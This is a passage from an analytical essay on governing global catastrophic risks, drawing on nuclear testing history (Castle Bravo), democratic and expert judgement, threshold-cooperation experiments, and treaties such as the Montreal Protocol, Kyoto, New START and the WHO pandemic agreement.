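Fisher and Sandberg describe global threats as parts of a single network, in which a small change in one place can cause sudden and unpredictable changes elsewhere. A warmer climate can help crop pests survive the winter, and food shortages can contribute to revolutions and wars, which disrupt food supplies in turn. They conclude that people must consider the governance of the network as a whole. This is hard to reconcile with their advice to fit the system to the problem, if that means giving each risk a different authority.

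The links do not justify central command, however. Fisher and Sandberg think that opportunities for control from the top are very limited in such a network, and that a governing body can itself become a source of instability. The conditions they consider necessary include humility about prediction, quick and flexible decisions, and monitoring that leads directly to action. A shared monitoring body could warn that failed harvests were raising the risk of war between two nuclear-armed neighbours, but grain ministries, relief agencies and military commanders would still have to act on the warning separately.

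## Does greater expertise justify moving authority upward?

One argument for moving authority upward is that expertise is scarce. A body that warns when failed harvests raise the risk of war, for example, would need people who understand crops, climate and armies. Most countries have few such people, and even fewer specialists in engineered viruses or nuclear weapons. According to this argument, the risks are technical, a mistake could be irreversible, and most governments cannot tell a sound safety calculation from a bad one, so authority should go to those who can. A global body could recruit the best people from every country.

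The history of the atomic bomb gives the argument some support. Ord (2022) finds that scientific work took only 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, but the United States could not simply buy more talent because no country could have found many more elite scientists before the war ended. Half of the German nuclear physicists whose work was cited before 1933 emigrated, which helped the Allies and held Germany back. Bringing experts together also corrected mistakes. British and German physicists both measured graphite wrongly and rejected it as a material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. The Americans told the British about the error, but nobody told the Germans, who had to rely on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

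Giving authority to those with the most expertise does not always move it upward. In 1945 the people who knew most about nuclear explosions worked at Los Alamos, a secret laboratory in New Mexico. If expertise alone had determined who should control the bomb, control would have gone to the laboratory or the government that funded it, not to the new United Nations.

### What an authority needs besides knowledge

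To protect people from a catastrophe, an authority needs knowledge of the risk, a reason to care about everyone it threatens, and the power to bind those who could cause it. Hiring better scientists adds only knowledge. A physicist who can calculate where fallout will land may not answer to the people who live there, and an inspector who knows that a foreign laboratory is unsafe may have no power to close it.

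These requirements are hard to separate when a disaster has several causes, because ignorance is usually one of them. The American nuclear tests are a clearer case because the people who ran them had the best knowledge available. Any fault in the arrangement must therefore have had a cause other than ignorance.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything before it on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release more heat. If that heat kept the reaction going, it could spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the work on the bomb's design, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

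The physicists rechecked their calculations and found that hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, had always thought ignition was impossible. The first nuclear test, in July 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere.

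The scientists deserve credit for checking, but Ord points out that wartime secrecy ruled out external review and that the people judging whether the bomb was safe badly wanted their country to have it. When Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in 1946, they called for further work because the reasoning was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The government kept their report classified until 1973.

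Outside review is worth having even when the experts are excellent, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that one safety calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and that one such error in a hundred hides a real catastrophe. The risk is then one in 100,000, even if the physicists calculated a much smaller one. If independent reviewers catch nine errors out of ten, the risk falls to about one in a million.

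Better review would still not have settled who should decide whether to accept the remaining risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, roughly 94 per cent of them outside the United States. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had been willing to go ahead if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Bethe called the claim nonsense, but it is a useful hypothetical. A three-in-a-million chance of killing 2.3 billion people amounts to 6,900 deaths on average, before counting anyone born later. Physicists are the right people to estimate the chance, but their training does not qualify them to judge whether getting the bomb before Hitler justified taking it. A Brazilian might have rejected the risk, while a Pole under German occupation might have accepted a higher one.

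### Castle Bravo and the people downwind

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because of the mistake about lithium described earlier. Bostrom notes that the scientists had put the yield between 4 and 8 megatons, so they also misjudged their margin of error.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the area of the fallout from the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test at 7,000 square miles. Documents in the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) show that American forces evacuated 236 islanders, but did not reach the people of Rongelap, 110 miles from the test, until two days after the explosion. The fallout also contaminated the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*. Nobody had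 warned them of a test, and they were fishing 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the US Navy had drawn to keep foreign observers away, without considering health. One of the crew died that September of liver ailments that the radiation may have aggravated. When the Japanese doctors treating the men asked what the radioactive ash contained, American specialists refused to tell them, for security reasons.

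In April, Marshallese representatives petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or, failing that, to secure proper precautions, safety instruction and compensation. The United States conceded that these suggestions were "eminently reasonable", but maintained that the tests served general peace and security and that there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on the islanders' health. The test series continued until 14 May. The US National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout might account for 55 per cent of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and a neighbouring atoll, according to the National Security Archive.

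The islands were a UN trust territory under American administration, so in a formal sense a higher authority already existed. No body involved had everything it needed to protect the people downwind:

| Body in 1954 | Knowledge of the bomb | Reason to care about those downwind | Power to stop the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US government | The best in existence | Weak, since they were not its voters | Yes |
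| Congress of the Marshall Islands | Very little | Strong for the islanders | No |
| Japanese government | What its own scientists could work out | Strong for the fishermen | No |
| United Nations | Very little | Yes, through the trusteeship | No |

The decision belonged with a body that also answered to the islanders and the Japanese, because the harm reached them. This follows from the ordinary principle that an authority should extend as far as the effects of its decisions. The principle does not require the wider body to be more expert, and here that body would have known less about bombs than the Americans did.

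A wider body would probably have missed the lithium error too. Outsiders would have had to study the design to find it, and the Americans had good reason not to circulate the design. But outsiders could have asked how far the fallout would travel if the yield were double the prediction, who lived within that distance, and whether anyone had warned them. The Americans could have answered these questions without explaining how to build the device.

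Widening a body's membership can bring in more selfish interests, and a broad body protects outsiders only if its rules stop members from trading away the outsiders' safety. In April 1954 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a moratorium on nuclear testing because they expected the Soviet Union to exploit or break it. A committee with a Soviet member might well have blocked American tests for reasons unrelated to the islanders.

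More expertise did not end testing of this kind. The accident caused outrage around the world, which contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty took almost a decade, during which the Soviet Union exploded a bomb more than three times as powerful.

### Cremer and Kemp's case for democratic judgement

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) extends the same complaint to the whole study of existential risk. The field's main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich donors pay for much of the work. Cremer and Kemp argue that its most influential writers define an existential catastrophe partly by their own unusual values. Some definitions would count a billion years of peaceful and equal life without much new technology as a catastrophe, alongside extinction. People who reject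 those values would rank the risks differently and want different remedies.

They therefore want to separate the scientific study of how people might die out from the ethical question of which futures are worth which risks. Research on the causes of extinction can be fairly technical, but policies to reduce the risk should go through assemblies of ordinary citizens, who deliberate and vote before a wider public approves the policies.

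Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for making these decisions democratically. First, humanity's future is a common project, so anyone who wants to exclude people from it needs a compelling argument. Second, diverse groups make better decisions than small groups of abler individuals. Third, democracy works as a fail-safe, because voters are unlikely to tolerate a policy that could kill a large share of them. As evidence, they point out that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and that citizens' assemblies on the climate have recommended far-reaching measures. They answer the objection that the public is too biased to take catastrophes seriously by saying that experts more often complain of the opposite, for example that people are too afraid of nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

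The fail-safe works only if voters know about the danger and share it, and Castle Bravo met neither condition. The Eisenhower administration tried to keep the words "hydrogen" and "thermonuclear" out of public discussion, and the worst of the fallout landed on people who had no vote in American elections. Even a more democratic United States might have run the same test. Cremer and Kemp's argument is therefore strongest as a case for including the people at risk, wherever they live, and they do suggest assemblies of citizens from around the world.

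The evidence on wars and famines is also less reassuring about unfamiliar dangers, because famine is visible and a government that allows one can expect to lose the next election. If Shulman and Thornley are right that Americans would gain from far more spending on catastrophe prevention, voters in a large democracy have failed to demand something in their own interest. Excessive caution does not make up for this neglect, since a public that fears genetic engineering might reject a life-saving vaccine.

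Many publics and small states may lack the capacity to make these judgements. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which draws lessons from the failed Baruch Plan for atomic energy, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find that the public can be an important force for cooperation but is also "manipulable and poorly informed". Large governments struggle too. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) imagines an official who hears some experts warn of disaster and others deny that it is possible. He writes that a common response is to ignore the problem.

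Lack of expertise is a serious objection to asking citizens or small states to do the technical work, but a much weaker objection to giving them a say, though not necessarily a veto, in how much danger to accept. The Marshallese could not have predicted the yield of a lithium bomb, but they could explain that their lives depended on access to their land, and they asked for precautions that the American government itself found reasonable.

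### When do many judges beat a few experts?

Part of the case for collective judgement rests on the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. It applies when a question has a right answer, the judges decide independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong. A majority is then more reliable than any one judge, and its reliability approaches certainty as the number of judges grows. If 101 judges are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 such judges, the figure is over 99.9 per cent.

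Condorcet's jury theorem can also count against large electorates. If each judge is right only 45 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 judges is right just 16 per cent of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure. Experts also do better in groups. Five independent experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time reach a correct majority in 94 per cent of cases.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If the 101 judges learned the subject from three textbooks, about a third from each, and everyone repeats their book's answer, the majority is only as reliable as a majority of three. If each book is right 55 per cent of the time, independently of the others, that majority is right only 57 per cent of the time. At Los Alamos in 1954, everyone who assumed that one lithium isotope would not contribute would have voted the same way, and another hundred physicists with that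 assumption would not have made the vote more reliable. Separate institutions reduce the problem but do not remove it. British and German laboratories made the same mistake about graphite while their countries were at war with each other.

Cremer and Kemp rely on a related result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of individually better ones. The model assumes that everyone can recognise a better solution once somebody finds it. This is plausible when neighbours are deciding how to share water, but much less so when they must compare two calculations about nuclear fusion. The result is therefore a good reason to recruit experts from different disciplines and countries, but a weaker reason to ask the general public to check their equations.

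Neither result helps much when people disagree about what they want. There is a right answer to whether lithium-7 adds to an explosion, but disagreement over whether islanders should bear a risk for the sake of American security is partly a conflict of interests. A vote on that question measures how many people are on each side, so who gets to vote matters more than how accurate the voters are.

### Pooling expertise without pooling authority

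Governments can share knowledge through a scientific panel without giving up the right to decide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments set up in 1988, brings together scientists from many countries to assess published research. A small island state that could not run its own climate models gets the same assessment as the United States, and the panel cannot order either country to cut emissions.

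Such panels have weaknesses. Governments approve the climate panel's main summaries line by line, which lets them soften the wording. Advice can also contain unstated value judgements. Cremer and Kemp warn that a numerical estimate can make personal intuitions look objective, so a panel should publish its assumptions and disagreements along with its figures. Phillips-Robins proposes something similar at the national level, with American agencies reporting every year on the catastrophic risks in their field and including experts' estimates and the uncertainty around them.

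A shared inspectorate collects evidence that a state might prefer to hide. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors from many countries to measure nuclear material and compare it with what governments have declared. In March 2003 its director told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. The inspectors were right. Countries without their own intelligence services could rely on the findings, but the agency had no power over states that ignored them.

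Pooling knowledge only works if people read what others find. Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly and published the result in a prominent journal in 1940, but German physicists seem not to have noticed it. Secrecy is a harder obstacle. Climate scientists can publish nearly everything, whereas a panel on engineered viruses or weapons might have to keep its most important findings from the public it was meant to inform. The panel could still let cleared reviewers from several countries examine the evidence and publish only their conclusions, though outsiders would then have to trust the reviewers.

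### Which jobs should go where the experts are?

Research should generally happen where the expertise is, preferably in several places whose researchers have different training and employers. The need for expertise is also a good reason for countries to pool monitoring, since few can afford every instrument and specialist. A small expert body can set technical standards, such as those for screening synthetic DNA.

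A body that represents the people exposed to a risk should decide how much of it to accept and whether to permit a particular dangerous act. Enforcement should go to whoever has power over those who could cause the harm, which may be a national police force or a group of states with little scientific knowledge of its own.

Experts should still be heard on policy. During the war, President Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small political committee, and his adviser Vannevar Bush told the atomic scientists not to discuss it. Ord considers this a large mistake, because the scientists had thought harder about the bomb's consequences than the politicians had. The physicist Niels Bohr, for example, wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, to try to prevent an arms race. Bohr persuaded Roosevelt, but Churchill rejected the idea.

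The scientists disagreed, however, even though they all knew the same physics. In 1945 Teller suggested that using the bomb in war might improve the chances of peace by showing people how terrible it was, while most of his colleagues feared that it would set a precedent. Ord prefers to commission the experts' advice in writing and leave the decision-makers free to reject it. For a test like Castle Bravo, the advice would have had to go to the islanders' representatives as well as the president.

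## What states have achieved without a world government

Even excellent advice about a danger changes little if each government waits for the others to act. Bostrom expects governments to act too late when no higher authority can compel them. His opponents can answer that states have already eradicated a disease and stopped the destruction of the ozone layer without a world government. This part of the dispute is factual, and both history and laboratory games provide a fair amount of evidence on it.

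### Coordination and enforcement

The economist Scott Barrett argues that states coordinate well but enforce agreements poorly. Coordination is enough when each state wants to do its part as long as the others do theirs, as drivers keep to one side of the road because everybody else does. In other cases, each state does better by shirking, no matter what the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to escape it needs enforcement.

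Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that the same danger can require either coordination or enforcement, depending on how precisely people know where disaster begins. He starts from a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran with groups of six students. Each player gets €40 and, in each of ten rounds, pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise each player has a 90 per cent chance of losing it all. If all six pay €20, each keeps €20, and nobody can gain by paying less because the fund would then fall short. If nobody pays, each can expect only €4, but no single player can reach €120 alone. Everyone prefers the outcome in which all pay, so the players only need to coordinate on it. Half of Milinski's ten groups failed to reach €120, and Barrett thinks the main reason was almost certainly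 that the rules did not let them talk.

A treaty would make success much easier. If one player refused to sign, the other five would do best to cut their payments to €16.80 each, or €84 in total. The outsider would then have to pay the missing €36 or face probable ruin, and could expect to keep about €4 either way. The signatories would keep €23.20 each. Refusing to sign would cost the outsider €16 without anyone having to impose a penalty.

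This works only if people know the threshold. If they don't, one more euro only makes disaster slightly less likely, so each player has a reason to let somebody else pay it.

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in a 2014 experiment, which *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes in detail. Players in groups of ten bought poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target and pledged their own contributions, but the pledges were not binding.

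Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of *R* chips. Within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*R*, so its value to the person who buys it is

*v* = 0.05 + 15/*R* euros.

A selfish player should buy a €1 chip only if *v* is more than 1, which requires a range of less than about 16 chips.

| Announced threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
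| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the chip that reaches 150 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

All ten players benefit from every chip, so even in the bottom row a €1 chip is worth €2 to the group. Ten groups played under each condition, and the results fit the theory closely. All thirty groups that faced the three widest ranges failed.

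Hurlstone and colleagues made the game more like real negotiations, in which scientists may detect an approaching threshold only late. They put 240 people into groups of six, with ten groups in each of four treatments. Players had $40 each and, as in Milinski's game, paid into a fund over ten rounds. If the fund fell short of a threshold, each player lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and two-thirds of these groups received an unexpected warning in round six that narrowed the range.

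| Treatment | Average paid by a group | Groups that paid at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold known to be $120 | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 70% | 61% |

The last column allows for the chance that a group facing an uncertain threshold could pay $120 and still be unlucky. The precise warning clearly made players pay more in the second half of the game. It also seems to have improved their chances, but with only ten groups per treatment, the difference could be due to luck. Even with a precise warning, people took a surprising risk. They could have guaranteed their safety by paying $22 each, $2 more than a fair share of $120, but only two groups in ten paid enough.

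### What students can show about states

These experiments can isolate a single cause. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups differed only in what they knew about the threshold, so the drop from 80 per cent to zero is strong evidence that uncertainty undermines cooperation, at least among strangers playing for small sums. The 80 per cent figure is not an estimate of states' chances of avoiding a danger whose threshold they know.

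Hurlstone's players came from an Australian campus, were 24 years old on average, and took home about $20. They all started with the same amount and spent only their own money, whereas a finance minister spends other people's money and has to deal with lobbies and elections. Jagers, Harring and colleagues (2019), in *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, doubt that small-group experiments represent problems like climate change well. They argue that as the number of actors grows, it becomes harder to watch everybody, and representatives may pursue their own interests instead of those of the people they represent. They conclude that large-scale cooperation usually needs a third party to organise it, which could be a trade association or a social movement as well as a state.

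Unlike the students, states can also pay each other, restrict trade and retaliate over decades. The games could therefore make cooperation look harder or easier than it is.

The small stakes in the chip game matter most for existential risk. If each player stood to lose €100 instead of €15, one more chip would be worth €1.05 to its buyer even in the widest range, and a selfish player would buy it. Barrett discusses an extreme case in which the possible losses are so terrible that every country should do all it can, whether or not the others join in. He doubts that people value their survival that highly, but a danger that could kill most of a country's own citizens still gives its government less reason to free-ride, as Shulman and Thornley's figures for the United States also suggest. A government will pay to reduce such a danger only if it believes the danger is real.

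### Smallpox was not an easy success

In 1959, the World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, adopted a plan to eradicate smallpox. The WHO intensified the campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the campaign during the Cold War. An American, D. A. Henderson, led the intensified campaign, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine.

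The campaign to eradicate smallpox had trouble raising money, although eradication should have been one of the easiest global goods to provide. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, puts the benefits to the world at more than 400 times the cost. Some countries could not eliminate the disease without help, and rich countries had good reason to provide it, but according to *Smallpox and Global Governance*, each donor expected others to pay. According to the campaign's official history, success was never certain, even in the last few years.

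Barrett told Dreifus (2015) that smallpox eradication and the ozone treaty were probably the two greatest successes of modern cooperation, and that in both cases "the world cooperated flawlessly". His own research on smallpox does not support "flawlessly". If states found it hard to fund a project that repaid its cost 400 times over, we should expect them to neglect many that would repay theirs only ten times over.

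The disease also had features that dangerous technologies lack. No government wanted its people to have smallpox. A case was easy to recognise, and once the virus had gone from a country, the people there did not have to give up anything to keep it away. Controlling weapons requires every government to restrain itself indefinitely, and here the Soviet record is much worse. While donating vaccine, the Soviet government was also developing the virus as a weapon. It joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. This is some of the best evidence for Bostrom's side, because a great power broke the ban on a huge scale and the other parties had no means of inspecting its laboratories.

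### Why the ozone treaty worked

In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set falling limits on production and use. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that the treaty began with 24 countries and eventually included every UN member, and that CFCs were phased out in developed countries by 1995 and everywhere by 2010. *Lessons for COP30* reports an overall reduction of 98 per cent in ozone-depleting substances.

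Two parts of the Montreal Protocol made it hard for countries to stay out. Members could not trade in CFCs, or in products that used them, with non-members, and rich members helped pay poorer members' costs. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how both affected India, which had planned to expand its use of CFCs. By 1992 India's potential market was shrinking as more countries joined, and it signed in return for help with the cost of replacements.

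The trade ban turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. If joining would cost a country $100 million, and staying out would cost it $2 million for each member it cannot trade with, the country saves money by staying out when there are 24 members, but by joining once there are more than 50. Each new member then increases the saving for the next country to join. This requires no world authority, but enough countries have to join early to make joining worthwhile for the rest.

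The success of the ozone treaty also has less flattering explanations. CFCs had a narrow range of uses, and DuPont, the main American producer, no longer earned much from them and stood to profit from substitutes. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* mentions that some scholars class ozone as a "benign" problem for the European Community, meaning one on which its members' interests largely coincided. But Stephen Andersen, who worked on the issue at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Inside Climate News that companies opposed the treaty until it was signed and thought they had blocked it. At a meeting about alternatives just before the signing, they had little to offer, but soon afterwards they found that they could do more than they had expected. If Andersen is right, the treaty itself helped make CFCs cheap to replace.

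### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for industrial countries but had no comparable penalty. It could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrial countries to account for at least 55 per cent of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions. Barrett noted soon afterwards that several American senators wanted a vote only to reject it, and that President Clinton would not submit it to the Senate without more participation from developing countries. The United States never ratified it, and it did not take effect until 2005.

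Countries that did join Kyoto could miss their targets with little penalty. Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) says that Britain and Australia met theirs with little effort and a lot of luck, while emissions in Canada and New Zealand rose steeply without consequences. Canada later withdrew. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, did more to limit climate change than Kyoto because CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Barrett (2016) cites research showing that Montreal cut greenhouse emissions by four to five times as much as Kyoto was meant to.

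Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, and the others review its progress. Shortly before the signing, Barrett and Dannenberg tested this arrangement in a game played with poker chips. Inside Climate News reports that review led players to set a higher group goal and pledge more, but barely increased their contributions. Governments can also leave the agreement without penalty, as the United States has done twice, most recently in January 2026.

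The climate economist Nathaniel Keohane thought in 2021 that it was too early to call the Paris Agreement a failure, because regular targets and open reporting were only starting to take effect. Projected warming has fallen since then, but much of the drop is due to cheaper solar panels and batteries, which countries might have bought without the agreement.

The political scientist Jessica Green thinks the main obstacle to climate action is the power of fossil-fuel companies over governments, not the temptation for countries to free-ride. If she is right, a global authority would help less, because it would also be lobbied.

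Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, worried that trade restrictions severe enough to enforce a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy. Fossil fuels are used throughout the economy, so a country that banned trade with high emitters would hurt itself badly and might not go through with it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found that linking trade to a public good can help or hurt. At best, it creates a coordination problem like the one in the Montreal Protocol. If too few countries cooperate, the world may lose some of its trade and still not get the public good.

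Barrett would therefore break the problem into separate agreements on individual gases and industries. One model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which targets a group of greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs. He is not sure that such agreements would keep warming within the Paris limits.

### Eighty years of nuclear arms control

Many nuclear scientists argued after 1945 that only a world government with a monopoly on force could prevent a nuclear war, according to Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for a world parliament. The Baruch Plan for atomic energy failed in 1946, and for the eighty years since, states have tried to manage the danger by other means.

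States have limited the spread of nuclear weapons better than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme probably all helped. But states can leave the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

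The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on their first limits on long-range missiles until 1972, and the number of warheads in the world kept rising until 1986. It then fell from about 70,000 to about 12,000, as the Cold War ended and a series of treaties set lower limits. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The two countries enforced these treaties on each other. Each could count the other's missiles by satellite and send inspectors, and each knew that its rival could respond to cheating by building more weapons.

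Enforcement of this kind depends on both sides wanting the agreement to continue. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the treaty's limits. In September 2025 it offered to keep respecting them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The two governments had not made this a binding agreement when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, so the two largest nuclear arsenals had no legal limits for the first time in decades. Any successor would be harder to negotiate, because China is rapidly enlarging its arsenal and a treaty between two countries would no longer cover all the main rivals.

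The long absence of nuclear war does not prove that the system is fairly safe. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so at least two rival states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years. The next table shows how likely 77 years without nuclear war would have been at different levels of risk.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of none in 77 years | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
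| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 3% | 10% | 95% |

A risk of 3 per cent a year now looks unlikely, but the record barely helps us choose between the other two rows, 0.1 and 1 per cent. Someone who initially thought those two equally likely should now favour the lower by only about two to one. Yet at 1 per cent a year, a nuclear war in the next century would be more likely than not.

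The evidence is weaker still for dangers that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record a failure. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so this problem only partly affects the nuclear record.

Even if the risk of nuclear war has been low, treaties may not be the reason. Fear of retaliation probably did more to prevent a deliberate attack, and luck helped keep false alarms from starting a war. Bostrom can fairly say that states have not solved the nuclear problem, but his critics can just as fairly reply that states have cut their arsenals by more than four-fifths and that nobody has shown a world government could have done it more safely.

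### A pandemic agreement without much force

In December 2021, the WHO's members decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty. Conditions should have been ideal, since Covid-19 had just killed millions of people and shown every government the danger of being unprepared. Aeon's *Why planetary problems need a new approach to politics* describes diplomats who worked twelve-hour days and still could not agree. The hardest issue was "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Countries that found a dangerous new pathogen would have to share samples and data quickly, and poorer countries wanted a guaranteed share of the resulting vaccines and drugs in return.

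The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but only by postponing the rules for sharing pathogens and the benefits from their use to an annex. Under the main text, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make during a pandemic, and to donate at least half of that share. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, which it had hoped to do in May 2026. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* already lists the agreement among the most important treaties on biological threats, although the agreement was not yet in force in 2026.

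The WHO Pandemic Agreement would not give the WHO power over states. Its text rules out any authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving the WHO and took no part in the final talks on the agreement.

This outcome fits Barrett's distinction quite well. Governments readily agreed that everybody would be better off with faster warnings and more vaccine. They found it much harder to agree on promises they would want to break in an emergency. A country with a vaccine factory will be under great pressure to vaccinate its own people first, and the agreement would not penalise it for doing so.

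### Do treaties usually achieve their aims?

Famous successes and failures may be unusual. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) tried to assess treaties in general. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the researchers searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Of these, 82 reported enough detail for a statistical synthesis, and the work covered 53 treaties.

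A study co-written by Mathieu Poirier found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. It found no significant effect on average in the other five fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and the sea, and security. Poirier answered "Not really" when Nautilus asked him whether treaties work.

Some treaties may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a trade agreement that does not deal with children, was associated with less child labour.

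Outside trade and finance, enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only feature of treaty design associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier said that treaties among fewer than about five countries also seemed to do better than those with hundreds of parties. The effects were largest around the time of signing and faded later, so the attention surrounding a negotiation may matter more than the resulting law.

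People who want stronger global governance can take comfort from the result on enforcement. People who prefer smaller groups of states can cite the result on forums. Both should be careful, because the evidence has serious limits:

- *Coverage.* More than 250,000 treaties exist, and 53 is a tiny and unrepresentative share of them. (*Lessons for COP30* mistakenly describes the work as an analysis of all 250,000.)
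- *Selection.* Governments choose which treaties to join. If they join those they would have obeyed anyway, a comparison with non-members makes treaties look too effective. If they join because they have a serious problem, it makes treaties look useless. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that selection is a real problem but argues that a treaty can attract willing states and still restrain them.
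- *Disagreement between methods.* K4D's *Drivers of Compliance with International Human Rights Treaties* (2021) notes that case studies tend to find more benefit than large statistical studies, because they can follow how local activists use a treaty. They are also less systematic.
- *Universal treaties.* When every country has joined, as with Montreal, there are no outsiders left for comparison.

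The last limit is a particular problem here because a study of this kind cannot detect the prevention of something rare. If a treaty halved the yearly risk of nuclear war from 1 to 0.5 per cent, the chance of fifty years without a war would rise from 61 to 78 per cent. The treaty would be enormously valuable, but there would most likely be no war in those fifty years with or without it. Rhodes and Kemp found only a handful of studies on whether existing international law is fit for global catastrophic risks. The synthesis therefore gives good reason to distrust treaties that rely on reporting alone, but it is weak evidence of how well states prevent extinction.

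A government that breaks trade rules by raising its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs, which hurts it directly. Poirier said that trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. But when a country emits more carbon or neglects its laboratories, its neighbours cannot punish it by doing the same without hurting themselves, so the good results for trade do not show that states can enforce any agreement they like.

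### How long agreements take and what prompts them

Even the successes were slow.

| Aim | Starting point | Main agreement or campaign | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End smallpox | 1959, first global plan | 1967, intensified campaign | Last natural case after 18 years |
| Protect the ozone layer | 1974, scientists' warning | 1987, Montreal Protocol | CFCs phased out worldwide after 36 years |
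| Limit the superpowers' nuclear arsenals | 1946, Baruch Plan | 1972, first limits on missiles | World total began to fall after 40 years; last limits expired in 2026 |
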